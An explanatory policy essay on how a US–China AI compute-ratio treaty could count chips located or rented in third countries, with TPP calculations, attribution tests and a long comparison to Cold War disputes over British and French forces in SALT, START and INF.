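# Counting allies' and third countries' computing power in a US–China AI ratio

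## What a compute ratio measures and whose compute is in doubt

A compute ratio is the ratio of one state's computing power for artificial intelligence to another's. "Compute" means the processing capacity of the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. Two governments could agree to fix this ratio, much as earlier treaties fixed ratios of battleships or missiles. An agreed ratio is called a parity ratio, whether it is equal (1:1) or unequal (2:1, for example).

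The United States and China have no agreement on a ratio of AI computing power. If they wanted one, they would first have to settle which computers count toward each side, because much of the hardware that matters to both is in third countries, meaning states, allied or not, that would not be parties to the deal. Taiwan has the factories that make most advanced AI chips. American companies run data centers in the Gulf, Europe and Japan, and Chinese companies rent machines outside China. The ratio can vary widely depending on how those machines are counted.

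### Chips, data centers and rented machines

Most of the chips in question are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy, describes as especially critical for training state-of-the-art models. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. Nearly all of that work is multiplying large grids of numbers, which GPUs speed up by doing thousands of multiplications at once. Running a finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic, so the same chip can be used for both.

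Large models need many chips, so companies wire thousands of them together in a data center, a building with enough electricity, cooling and network cable to keep them working on a shared task. The company that owns the building or the chips often rents them out instead of using them itself. In cloud rental, a customer opens an account, sends code and data over the network, and pays by the hour or under a contract that may run for years. The chips stay in the data center, and their owner keeps legal title to them. The customer receives the trained model as a file, which can be moved anywhere.

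Proposals for a numerical limit on AI most often focus on compute, largely because the other two main inputs, data and algorithms, are so hard to count. Both are information, so a laboratory can copy them with almost no effort, and no inspector can establish how much of them a country has. Chips are physical objects with published speeds. Few companies can make advanced ones, and large clusters draw enough power to be conspicuous. Chips also matter for more than training. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* says an advantage in compute gives the United States more research and development at home, more customers for American AI products, and more government influence over how others develop and use the technology.

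Compute is only a proxy for what a country's AI can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. This is less of a problem for a ratio than for a fixed ceiling, since an improvement that spreads to both countries leaves their relative position roughly unchanged. But an algorithm that one side keeps secret would shift the balance without changing the ratio. A ratio also does not slow either country down by itself, because two states at 4:1 that both double their compute every year will stay at 4:1.

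### Counting in TPP and H100-equivalents

Counting chips would be nearly useless, because a fast model can do ten times the work of a slow one. American export law uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits used to represent each number in the calculation. Chips typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by bit length offsets the difference. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts.

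The usual reference chip is the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nvidia's data sheet for the fastest version advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips many multiplications by zero. TPP uses the ordinary, "dense" speed, which is half as high:

1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 bits = 15,832

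Multiplying the H100's 16-bit speed, about 989.5 trillion operations per second, by 16 gives the same result, so an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. To express a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents, one adds up their TPP and divides by 15,800. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 2,368, or about 0.15 of an H100-equivalent, so 100,000 H20s count as roughly 15,000 H100-equivalents.

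TPP also understates the H20's usefulness for running finished models. The speed of that work often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, and the H20's memory delivers about 4 terabytes of data per second, against 3.35 for the H100. When running a finished model, an H20 therefore provides much more than 15 percent of an H100's performance. If negotiators settled on TPP, they would undercount the computing power of whichever side held more chips of this type.

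Other errors would matter less. TPP is a theoretical maximum, and large training runs commonly achieve less than half of it, but the shortfall cancels out of the ratio if it is proportionally the same for American and Chinese operators. The ratio would be wrong if one side had worse software or slower links between chips.

### Installed chips and new chips

A treaty could apply to the chips in service on a given day (a stock) or to the chips that enter service over a year (a flow). The two can give very different ratios. Suppose one country has 4 million H100-equivalents and adds 2 million a year, while another has 1 million and adds 1 million a year. The ratio of stocks is 4:1 and the ratio of flows is 2:1. If neither country retires any chips, the ratio of stocks falls to 3:1 after one year (6 million to 2 million) and about 2.7:1 after two (8 million to 3 million), and continues toward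 2:1. To keep the stocks at 4:1, the smaller country would have to halve its yearly additions to 500,000.

The stock of existing chips is closer to what a government fears, since chips already running can train a dangerous model. The flow of new chips may be easier to check, because they come from a handful of factories, while older chips could be in any warehouse. But if a flow limit didn't start with an inventory of existing chips, both sides would have to guess the total.

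An AI Frontiers article proposes something between the two, regulating a flow of chips in order to steer a ratio of stocks. Earlier US export controls tried to make the American compute advantage as large as possible. The article suggests aiming instead for a fixed, favorable advantage by pegging the quality of the chips that American firms may export to the performance of the chips that China makes for itself. It adds that quantity matters as much as quality, and mentions reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same TPP, so such an order would amount to more than 2 million H100-equivalents.

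By November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The two accounts may date from different times. Either way, orders are a poor basis for a treaty, because a chip counts toward neither the stock nor the flow until someone delivers and installs it.

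### Four tests for the same chips

Suppose an American cloud company owns 100,000 H100s made in Taiwan. It has installed them in a data center in the United Arab Emirates and rents them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet firm. Nothing about this arrangement would be unusual, yet there are at least four defensible ways to decide whose compute this is, and each gives a different answer.

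A location test counts compute toward the state where the chips are. These chips are in the Emirates, so a treaty between Washington and Beijing would count them for neither party. An ownership test counts compute toward the state where the owner's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, which makes these chips American. An access test counts compute toward the state whose companies or agencies use it, including by remote rental. This makes the chips Chinese if the treaty also traces users to their parent companies; otherwise, the subsidiary's registration would make them Singaporean. A production test counts the capacity to make chips rather than the chips installed, and that capacity is in Taiwan.

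The table shows how the ratio changes if the United States has 1 million other H100-equivalents and China has 250,000. These totals are also invented.

| Test | Where the 100,000 chips count | US total : Chinese total |
|---|---|---|
| Location | United Arab Emirates | 1,000,000 : 250,000 (4.0:1) |
| Ownership | United States | 1,100,000 : 250,000 (4.4:1) |
| Access | China | 1,000,000 : 350,000 (2.9:1) |
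| Production | Taiwan, as factory output | No stock ratio; a ratio of factory capacity instead |

Suppose the treaty requires a 4:1 ratio. Under the access test, China is over its limit unless the United States expands to 1.4 million chips, so the United States may add 400,000 because of the disputed chips. Under the ownership test, the United States is over its limit, and China may add 25,000 chips to restore the ratio. Both governments would therefore want third-country compute to count toward the other's total. In this example, Washington should favor the access test and Beijing the ownership test, but their preferences might well reverse for a data center with a different owner and tenant. A government could hardly choose its preferred rule without first working out who owns and who rents the chips.

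The tests also require different evidence. Satellites can spot a large data center, and power bills give some idea of what is inside. Establishing ownership requires company records, and shell companies can obscure who the owner is. Access is probably the hardest to establish. A tenant can leave at the end of the hour, so a treaty would need an average over some period, and only the cloud provider's records show who used what. Production is the easiest to observe because few plants make advanced chips, but a country can make many chips and sell nearly all of them abroad.

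A rule that combined the tests, counting both the chips a country owns and the chips it uses, would count the 100,000 chips twice, once for each side.

American policy already gives some weight to who can access compute. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. Regulators who restrict such rentals evidently regard the compute as Chinese in some sense that matters, even though China neither owns nor houses it. It is unclear whether Washington would accept the same principle in a treaty, where it would also apply to compute rented by Americans.

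### Where US–China talks stand

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington, from September 23 to 25, led to more specific plans. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists as its seventh item an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

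The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel under the name "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

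Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said before the meeting that the new dialogue would cover methods of testing models. Afterwards he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) noted that their dispute over chip exports remained open. They expect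 to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

None of these announcements contains a numerical limit on compute. As of early December 2026, the two countries have not agreed on a ceiling, a ratio or a common unit for expressing either. A ratio treaty is hypothetical, and most of the evidence about how it might work comes from laws, data and proposals made for other purposes.

The existing proposals disagree on whether China would sign such a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. If that is right, China would not accept a permanent 4:1 ratio, however the parties count computing power. The objection applies less directly to the fixed American advantage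 that AI Frontiers recommends, because the United States could pursue it through export licenses without China's agreement. That advantage would bind China only as long as China needed American chips. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting much smaller, with technical talks on narrowly defined risks. It would postpone red lines and restrictions on releasing models until the parties had rebuilt some trust, and keep any talks on export controls separate.

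The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over nuclear weapons. From the first strategic arms talks in 1969, the Soviet Union wanted British and French nuclear forces to count in the Western total because they too could strike Soviet territory. The United States maintained that it could negotiate only over its own forces. The two countries argued about this on and off for two decades and signed several treaties in that time.

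## SALT and START: strategic ceilings that left out Britain and France

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969 to limit "strategic" weapons, but the two delegations disagreed about what the word meant. Soviet negotiators applied it to any American or Soviet weapon that could strike the other country's territory, wherever the weapon was based. The Americans wanted it to cover only weapons of intercontinental range.

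### What counted as strategic

Geography made the Soviet definition lopsided. It counted American bombers in Europe or on aircraft carriers, because they could reach the Soviet Union, but not Soviet missiles of similar range aimed at West Germany or Britain, because they could not reach the United States. Negotiators called the American aircraft "forward-based systems". Russian Life (2007) summarizes the American reply that these forces were there to counter Soviet medium-range missiles and aircraft that threatened US allies, and that bargaining them away would have weakened American commitments. Moscow had no similar problem because, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes, its allies were near neighbors, while the United States had promised to defend countries overseas.

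British and French missiles met the Soviet definition too. Zubenko (2025) writes in *Beyond the Bilateral*, a report for the Moscow research institute PIR Center, that Soviet officials drew little distinction between the United States and its NATO allies and regarded British and French nuclear forces as largely under American operational command. This view fitted Britain, whose submarines carried American-made Polaris missiles, better than France, which had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966.

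In the first meetings, though, the Soviet delegation seemed more worried about China. Schroeder (1987), in *Arms Control and British and French Nuclear Forces*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports that the delegation kept returning to the danger that a third country might drag the superpowers into a nuclear war. Its complaint about Britain and France was that the United States could evade a limit by giving them weapons. It cited a 1957 American proposal to put ballistic missiles in West Germany, a later plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, and the Polaris sale. It therefore asked for a clause forbidding transfers. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied that third-country forces were outside the scope of the talks. He also warned President Nixon that the issue could divide the United States from its allies.

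Moscow was thus asking Washington both to count certain weapons and to stop supplying others. It dropped the second demand when a comprehensive agreement began to look unlikely. In May 1972 the two countries signed two narrower agreements. A treaty restricted missile defenses, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers (silos and submarine tubes) for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The Interim Agreement did not limit bombers, so it did not cover the forward-based aircraft.

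### The submarine numbers of 1972

The protocol to the Interim Agreement, reproduced in NTI's *SALT I*, gave the Soviet Union the higher submarine limits.

| | Submarines | Launchers on them |
|---|---|---|
| United States, existing force | 41 | 656 |
| United States, ceiling | 44 | 710 |
| Soviet Union, starting level | not stated | 740 |
| Soviet Union, ceiling | 62 | 950 |

Each side had to retire older launchers to reach its ceiling. The United States could go from 656 to 710 submarine launchers only by retiring 54 older ICBM launchers (Aerospace Corporation, 2021), and the Soviet Union had to dismantle an older launcher for each one it added above 740. The ceilings still allowed the Soviet Union about 1.34 submarine launchers for every American one.

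On May 17, nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov gave Moscow's justification in a "Statement of the Soviet Side". He said that America's NATO allies also had modern missile submarines. The Soviet Union therefore agreed that the United States and those allies could together have up to 50 submarines with up to 800 launchers, including 41 American submarines with 656 launchers. If the allies exceeded the number of submarines they had in service or under construction at signature, the Soviet Union would have the right to a corresponding increase.

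Subtracting the American force leaves 9 allied submarines with 144 launchers, or 16 per boat. This matches the four submarines Britain had and the five France planned, one of which was already in service, each with 16 launchers.

Counting those boats puts the West ahead at the starting levels. The Soviet level of 740 launchers was 84 above the American 656, but 60 below the Western total of 800. At the ceilings, the Soviet Union was allowed 950 launchers and the United States 710, a gap of 240. If the allies had 144, the Soviet lead over the West as a whole was only 96. The allied boats could account for 60 percent of the gap Washington had accepted.

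With 9 allied submarines, Semenov's limit of 50 left room for 41 American ones, although the protocol allowed 44. If the United States had used its full allowance, the Western total would have been 53 submarines and 854 launchers. This made little practical difference, because the agreement was due to expire in 1977 and the next American missile submarine could not be ready before 1978 or 1979, according to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of US briefing notes. Washington had also given Moscow a letter about the 54 old Titan missiles it would have had to trade in. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, mentioned the letter at a summit two years later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

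Semenov added that the agreed numbers only partially compensated the Soviet Union. He wanted later talks to close the American missile submarine bases abroad. American submarines based at Rota in Spain and Holy Loch in Scotland had a much shorter trip to their patrol areas than Soviet submarines did.

Smith answered on May 24 that the United States "does not accept the validity of the considerations" in the statement. On May 26, the day of the signing, Semenov read it out again and Smith rejected it again. Neither man's words bound the other side. After failing to get a ban on mobile land-based ICBMs, the Americans likewise announced unilaterally that they would consider any deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The two statements about submarines let Soviet leaders tell their generals that the agreement's numbers made up for Britain and France, and let American officials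 tell London and Paris that the same numbers did not count them.

The unequal ceilings have a good explanation unrelated to allies. According to the American briefing notes, the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year, enough to add 40 to 45 in five years, while the United States had no active program to build more. The Americans were fitting their missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile attack several targets, so they had more warheads on fewer launchers. A Soviet ceiling of 62 submarines was therefore worth having for the United States, even though it was higher than the American ceiling.

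Schroeder cites the analyst Eric Grove, who thought that Washington had tacitly conceded the Soviet lead partly to meet concerns about British and French submarines. She notes that others disagree and that the Interim Agreement does not mention those forces. Washington did know in advance how Moscow would defend the figures, because the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had given Kissinger a paper with much the same content in April. But the American wish to cap Soviet construction seems enough to explain the concession, and the United States would have had that reason even if Britain and France had owned no submarines.

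### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

Congress made it hard for a president to accept a lower American number again and let Moscow give its own reasons for the difference. When it approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat and a leading critic of the deal. The amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental strategic forces than the Soviet Union. This was only a request, but any treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate. The word "intercontinental" mattered as much as the demand for equality because it excluded both the aircraft in Europe and the allied submarines from the comparison.

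By the autumn of 1974, the two sides were close to a deal that would allow the United States 2,200 missile launchers and heavy bombers through 1983, against 2,400 for the Soviet Union. The United States could then build up to 2,400 by the end of 1985. President Gerald Ford met Brezhnev near Vladivostok on November 23 to settle the terms. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vladivostok Summit* (1974) contains the American record of that evening.

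Brezhnev complained that the Americans paid little attention to geography and the forward-based systems. Anatoly Dobrynin, his ambassador in Washington, prompted him to bring up third countries as well. Brezhnev later said that the Americans described France as outside NATO, but "it is us and not you whom French missiles can reach."

Ford argued that Congress and the public would not accept unequal totals and that a treaty on those terms could help put opponents of détente in office. Kissinger, by now secretary of state, conceded that on purely strategic grounds he would have preferred a lasting inequality, with more launchers for the Soviet Union and more missiles with MIRVs for the United States. He explained that the last 200 American weapons would not be very good. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko replied that Soviet leaders would also face questions about the American bases in Europe,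 the fleet in the Mediterranean, and the nuclear weapons of France and Britain.

Ford then offered, "most reluctantly", to give up the submarine base at Rota, which he thought would meet some of Gromyko's concerns. Brezhnev later proposed full equality, with each side allowed 2,400 launchers and bombers and MIRVs on 1,320 of its missiles.

The two governments put the terms in writing on December 10. The Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire* shows that the new treaty was to run from October 1977 to the end of 1985. A heavy bomber would count as one delivery vehicle, but if it carried missiles with a range over 600 kilometers, each of those missiles would count separately. The document does not mention Britain, France or the forward-based systems.

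Moscow had several reasons not to hold out. The allied forces were small: by 1975, Britain and France each had 64 submarine-launched missiles, and the total of 128 was only about 5 percent of the 2,400 ceiling. Zubenko also estimates how much weight those missiles could deliver:

France: 64 missiles × 3,300 pounds = 211,200 pounds

Britain: 64 missiles × 2,750 pounds = 176,000 pounds

Adding Britain and France to the American total still left the West well behind the Soviet Union by this measure. Ford had told Brezhnev that he was postponing decisions on the defense budget until he saw how the talks went. Kissinger believed that Brezhnev had changed his position partly because he feared an arms race and wanted to start well with a new president.

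Zubenko argues that the Soviet Union used the allied forces mainly as leverage, especially over its new Backfire bomber, which the Americans wanted to count as strategic. The timing fits her account. Soviet negotiators said less about Britain and France when the Backfire was off the agenda, and they returned to the subject when talks on bombers and cruise missiles stalled in 1976. But the Soviet worry about these forces was probably real. Kissinger wrote to Ford that it was hard to see how Moscow could ignore British and French submarine missiles, "which are clearly no threat to us but a threat to them." In the talks before the summit, Brezhnev had strongly indicated to Kissinger that the British missiles were his main concern and implied that he might overlook the French ones.

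### Whether Moscow got silent compensation

Zubenko says that the Soviet Union took the British and French arsenals into account when it calculated its ceilings with the United States, in SALT II and again in the START talks of the 1980s. American officials denied from the start that Washington had allowed Moscow extra weapons to offset the allies, if that is what Zubenko means. At a press conference on November 24, 1974, the second day of the summit, Kissinger said there was no compensation for forward-based systems "and no other compensations."

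His public denial is weak evidence, because he could hardly have told the allies anything else. The minutes of the National Security Council (1974) are stronger evidence. On December 2, Ford told his senior advisers in private that there was no compensation for the forward-based systems or for British and French nuclear forces. Kissinger agreed, but admitted that the American aircraft in Europe could do the Soviet Union a lot of damage in a first strike. The defense secretary, James Schlesinger, urged him not to use that argument publicly. Officials who spoke this freely had little reason to hide from one another an allowance for the allies.

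Kissinger had an interest in making the bargain sound good. He told the Council that Brezhnev had begun by insisting that the Americans count British and French submarines. In the record of the evening, Brezhnev and Gromyko only raise allied forces as an argument against the American position. This difference affects how much the Soviets conceded, but not whether the Americans gave something up in return.

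The totals also include no allowance for British and French forces. An allowance would appear as a higher Soviet ceiling, and Brezhnev had just given up a temporary lead of 200, which would have more than covered the 144 allied launchers in Semenov's statement. A 1974 briefing paper at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library puts the existing American force at 1,054 ICBMs, 656 submarine missiles and almost 500 B-52 bombers, or about 2,200 in all. The equal ceiling therefore left the United States room to grow too.

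Soviet planners may still have taken Britain and France into account, by working out what they needed against all the countries that might attack them and finding 2,400 sufficient. But this would have been a private judgment about an acceptable number, and the United States would have conceded nothing.

Another version of the claim concerns heavy missiles, the very large ICBMs that only the Soviet Union had. Schroeder cites the journalist Strobe Talbott, who reported that the Soviets claimed to have kept their advantage in these missiles as compensation for the forward-based systems and the allied forces. The Vladivostok record gives this some support. The Americans had wanted to limit the Soviet Union to 180 heavy missiles with MIRVs. When Kissinger asked about that limit, Gromyko said it had been tied to the Soviet lead of 200 launchers, which was now gone. He had answered Ford's case against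 an unequal deal by pointing to allied and forward-based weapons, so those weapons seem indirectly connected to the lack of a limit on heavy missiles with MIRVs.

In return for dropping the limit on heavy missiles with MIRVs, however, Ford asked for freedom to arm American bombers as he liked. The next morning, he offered to ban bomber-carried missiles with a range over 3,000 kilometers if the Soviet Union would accept a limit of 200 heavy missiles with MIRVs. Brezhnev and Gromyko refused, and the two sides agreed to neither the limit nor the ban. They were bargaining over heavy missiles and bomber weapons, and neither side offered a concession on either to compensate for British or French submarines.

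The closest the United States came to compensating the Soviet Union was a concession on its submarine base at Rota, Spain. Ford offered it in direct response to Gromyko's list of complaints, and on November 24 Kissinger promised Brezhnev a letter stating that the United States did not intend to use the base for nuclear-armed submarines after 1983. Kissinger's denial to the press that same day was therefore too sweeping about American forward basing, though it seems accurate about Britain and France. The concession turned out to require little of the United States, which agreed in a 1976 treaty with Spain to withdraw its missile submarines from Rota by 1979.

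### SALT II and the promise not to circumvent

Leaving allies out of the count raised the older Soviet worry that the United States could sell Britain missiles that a treaty barred it from deploying itself. The usual remedy is a non-circumvention clause, a promise not to evade a treaty's limits through other states. Kissinger was surprised that the Soviets had not asked for one at Vladivostok, and he told the National Security Council that the United States would have to agree if the Soviets asked. Alexis Johnson, the American SALT negotiator, thought a well-drafted clause might even be useful, because it could stop the Soviet Union from building up weapons that the treaty did not cover.

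The treaty took another four and a half years. Jimmy Carter, who became president in 1977, wanted lower limits than Ford had agreed to and spoke of "wiping the slate clean", according to the Office of the Historian. Brezhnev resisted abandoning the Vladivostok package, and the two sides eventually kept its outline. Meanwhile, they had begun negotiating over non-circumvention, which alarmed the Europeans.

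Their main concern was the cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low enough to be hard to detect. The United States was developing new ones, and several NATO governments hoped to buy them or the technology. According to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979), US Defense Secretary Harold Brown told NATO ministers in December 1977 that Washington had not committed to withholding technology from its allies. A day later, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance assured them that any limits on cruise missiles in a planned three-year protocol would end when the protocol expired. Many Europeans suspected that the temporary limits would become permanent, because Moscow could make renewing them a condition of the next treaty.

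The Soviet Union reportedly read the clause as barring any transfer of cruise missiles or their technology, a reading the United States rejected. Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator who had become a critic of the treaty, thought the clause would ban significant transfers of the weapons the treaty limited, but found it unclear how far it would apply to components and technology.

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. In Article XII, each party promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner." The article does not list forbidden transfers. Soviet negotiators had sought an explicit ban, but the Americans had refused.

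Later that month, the United States gave its allies its own interpretation of Article XII in a statement to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body. It said that the article only spelled out a duty that any party to a treaty already has. Existing cooperation with allies would continue, including help in modernizing their forces. The United States would not supply types of weapons that the treaty forbade it to have, but it would decide case by case whether to transfer types that the treaty limited only in number.

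That last category covered submarine-launched missiles. In 1980, Britain decided to replace Polaris with Trident, another American missile, and Washington agreed to sell it. The Senate never voted on SALT II, so the treaty never came into force and nobody formally tested Article XII. But the Trident sale shows that the United States did not read the article as barring such transfers.

### START and the exception for Britain

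Brezhnev warned at the signing of SALT II that future strategic talks would have to include Britain and France. The Soviet Union pressed this demand hardest in separate talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, but it negotiated the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) with only the United States. The two countries signed it in July 1991. The treaty limited each to 1,600 missiles and heavy bombers and to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. British and French weapons did not count toward either country's total.

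START contained the ban on transfers that Moscow had first requested more than twenty years earlier. In an agreed statement attached to the treaty, the two countries promised not to transfer to third states any strategic offensive arms subject to its limits. Both that statement and Article XVI, on conflicting international commitments, exempted any pattern of cooperation, including obligations, that already existed between a party and a third state when the treaty was signed. Neither text names Britain, but the exemption obviously benefited the Trident program. The United States could continue to supply Britain, though it could not start a similar program with another ally.

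The exception applied to a relationship and set no limit on how many weapons could pass through it. Schroeder expected Trident to take Britain from 128 strategic warheads to as many as 512 in the 1990s:

4 submarines × 16 missiles × 8 warheads = 512

Britain later chose to carry fewer warheads, but the treaty did not require it to. The rule that Semenov announced in 1972 would not have helped Moscow either. It gave the Soviet Union the right to more submarines if the allies increased their number of submarines, and Britain was replacing four old boats with four new ones. A rule that counted warheads would have shown a possible fourfold increase.

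### New START and its expiry

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counting each heavy bomber as one, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to Zubenko, the negotiators did not discuss British and French arsenals. Article XIII again banned transfers to third parties and exempted existing patterns of cooperation.

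Russia returned to the subject after President Barack Obama proposed in June 2013 to cut deployed strategic warheads by up to a third below the New START limit. Russian officials were skeptical and said that further reductions would have to involve other nuclear states, including Britain and France. Their numerical case was stronger than Brezhnev's. Britain and France together have had roughly 400 deployed warheads in recent years, by public estimates. That is about 7 percent of the START limit of 6,000, 26 percent of New START's 1,550, and 39 percent of the roughly 1,033 that Obama's proposal would have left. The percentages are rough because the counting rules differed, but allied forces that stay the same size become more important with each cut by the superpowers.

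Moscow renewed its demand after both sides reached the New START limits in 2018. On February 21, 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation in the treaty. He said that before Russia returned to the question, it had to know how the British and French arsenals would be taken into account as part of NATO's combined strength. The suspension stopped inspections and data exchanges, though Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. The wider quarrel over Ukraine was a more immediate cause than the allied weapons, which were not new. But according to Zubenko, Russia now believes that further cuts that do not include all three Western nuclear powers would weaken its deterrent.

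In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The two governments made no formal agreement, and the treaty ended on February 5, 2026. President Trump called for a new, modernized treaty instead of an extension. Later that month, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

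The United States has said that a future arms control agreement must include China, while Russia wants it to include Britain and France. Zubenko found in late 2025 that neither Britain nor France was interested in joining strategic arms control, and she saw little chance of immediate progress because the initiative came mainly from Russia.

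## The INF talks: Soviet missiles matched to British and French ones

In SALT, Soviet negotiators had raised British and French weapons mostly as a complaint. The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) opened in Geneva in November 1981, and at the end of 1982 Moscow offered to keep exactly as many missiles facing Western Europe as Britain and France had between them, provided the United States deployed none there.

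### The SS-20 and the American reply

The Soviet Union began fielding the SS-20 in 1977. According to Zubenko, the missile was mobile and accurate, carried three independently targetable warheads, and had a range of 5,000 kilometers. It could reach all of Western Europe but hardly any of the United States, so the SALT limits did not cover it. Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party official who dealt with the defense industry, later said that a few party secretaries and the defense minister had decided to deploy it without consulting experts. Savranskaya and Blanton cite Kataev in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* to show how little thought Moscow gave to the political consequences.

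West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt worried that the SS-20 had upset the nuclear balance within Europe. Michael Quinlan, a senior British defense official, thought NATO needed intermediate-range missiles regardless of what the Soviets had, because it lacked a credible option between short-range battlefield weapons and an all-out strategic strike. Barton points out in *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies* that Schmidt's reasoning, unlike Quinlan's, left room for a deal in which neither side had such missiles.

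In December 1979, NATO ministers decided to offer Moscow negotiations while preparing to deploy 572 new American missiles. Deployment of the 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles was to begin in December 1983. The ministers ruled out negotiating over allied weapons or compensating the Soviet Union for them. The Pershing II, which would go only to West Germany, alarmed Moscow most. Soviet officials believed it could hit its targets five to eight minutes after launch, whereas NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20, according to *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021).

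On November 18, 1981, President Ronald Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option. The United States would cancel its planned deployment of 572 missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all the SS-20s and older SS-4s and SS-5s it already had.

### Where the number 162 came from

The first Soviet proposal covered aircraft as well as missiles. The Soviet Union claimed that each side had about 1,000 medium-range systems in or near Europe, and proposed that both reduce to 300 by 1990. It wanted to count 255 British and French systems toward the Western total, which would have left the United States with 45.

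Yuri Andropov, who had just become Soviet leader, made a simpler offer on December 21, 1982. The Soviet Union would keep 162 medium-range missiles in its European part, to offset the British and French ones, and the United States would deploy none. The number fits the British and French forces that Schroeder describes:

| Force | Missiles | Warheads per missile | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Polaris, on 4 submarines | 64 | 2 | 128 |
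| French M-20, on 5 submarines | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| French S-3, in silos | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Total | 162 | | 226 |

Schroeder says in one place that the French submarines carried 15 missiles each, which would make the total 157. But she also says they carried 80 warheads in all, one per missile, so each must have carried 16.

Andropov was offering 162 Soviet missiles against 162 British and French ones, which is parity if one counts by alliance but 162 to 0 if one counts only the two countries that would sign the treaty.

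The parity between alliances also depended on counting missiles rather than warheads. With three warheads each, 162 SS-20s carried 486 warheads, more than twice the British and French total. Even that comparison overstated Western strength, because a Polaris missile could not send its warheads to separate targets. If each Polaris counts as one warhead, the Soviet advantage was 3:1.

In May 1983, Andropov offered to match warheads instead. By the figures in the table, this should have cost him more than half of his 162 missiles, since 226 warheads would fit on about 75 SS-20s. Schroeder reports that it would have cost him only 17, because she puts the British and French total at 434. She does not explain the figure, and it is hard to reproduce. Each Polaris would have needed more than five warheads, when the British had just replaced a version with three by one with two. Much therefore depended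 on who counted the warheads:

| What the Soviet Union would match | British and French total | SS-20s allowed (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 162 | 162 |
| Warheads, by Schroeder's total | 434 | 145 |
| Warheads, with three per Polaris | 290 | 97 |
| Warheads, with two per Polaris | 226 | 75 |
| Warheads, with one per Polaris | 162 | 54 |

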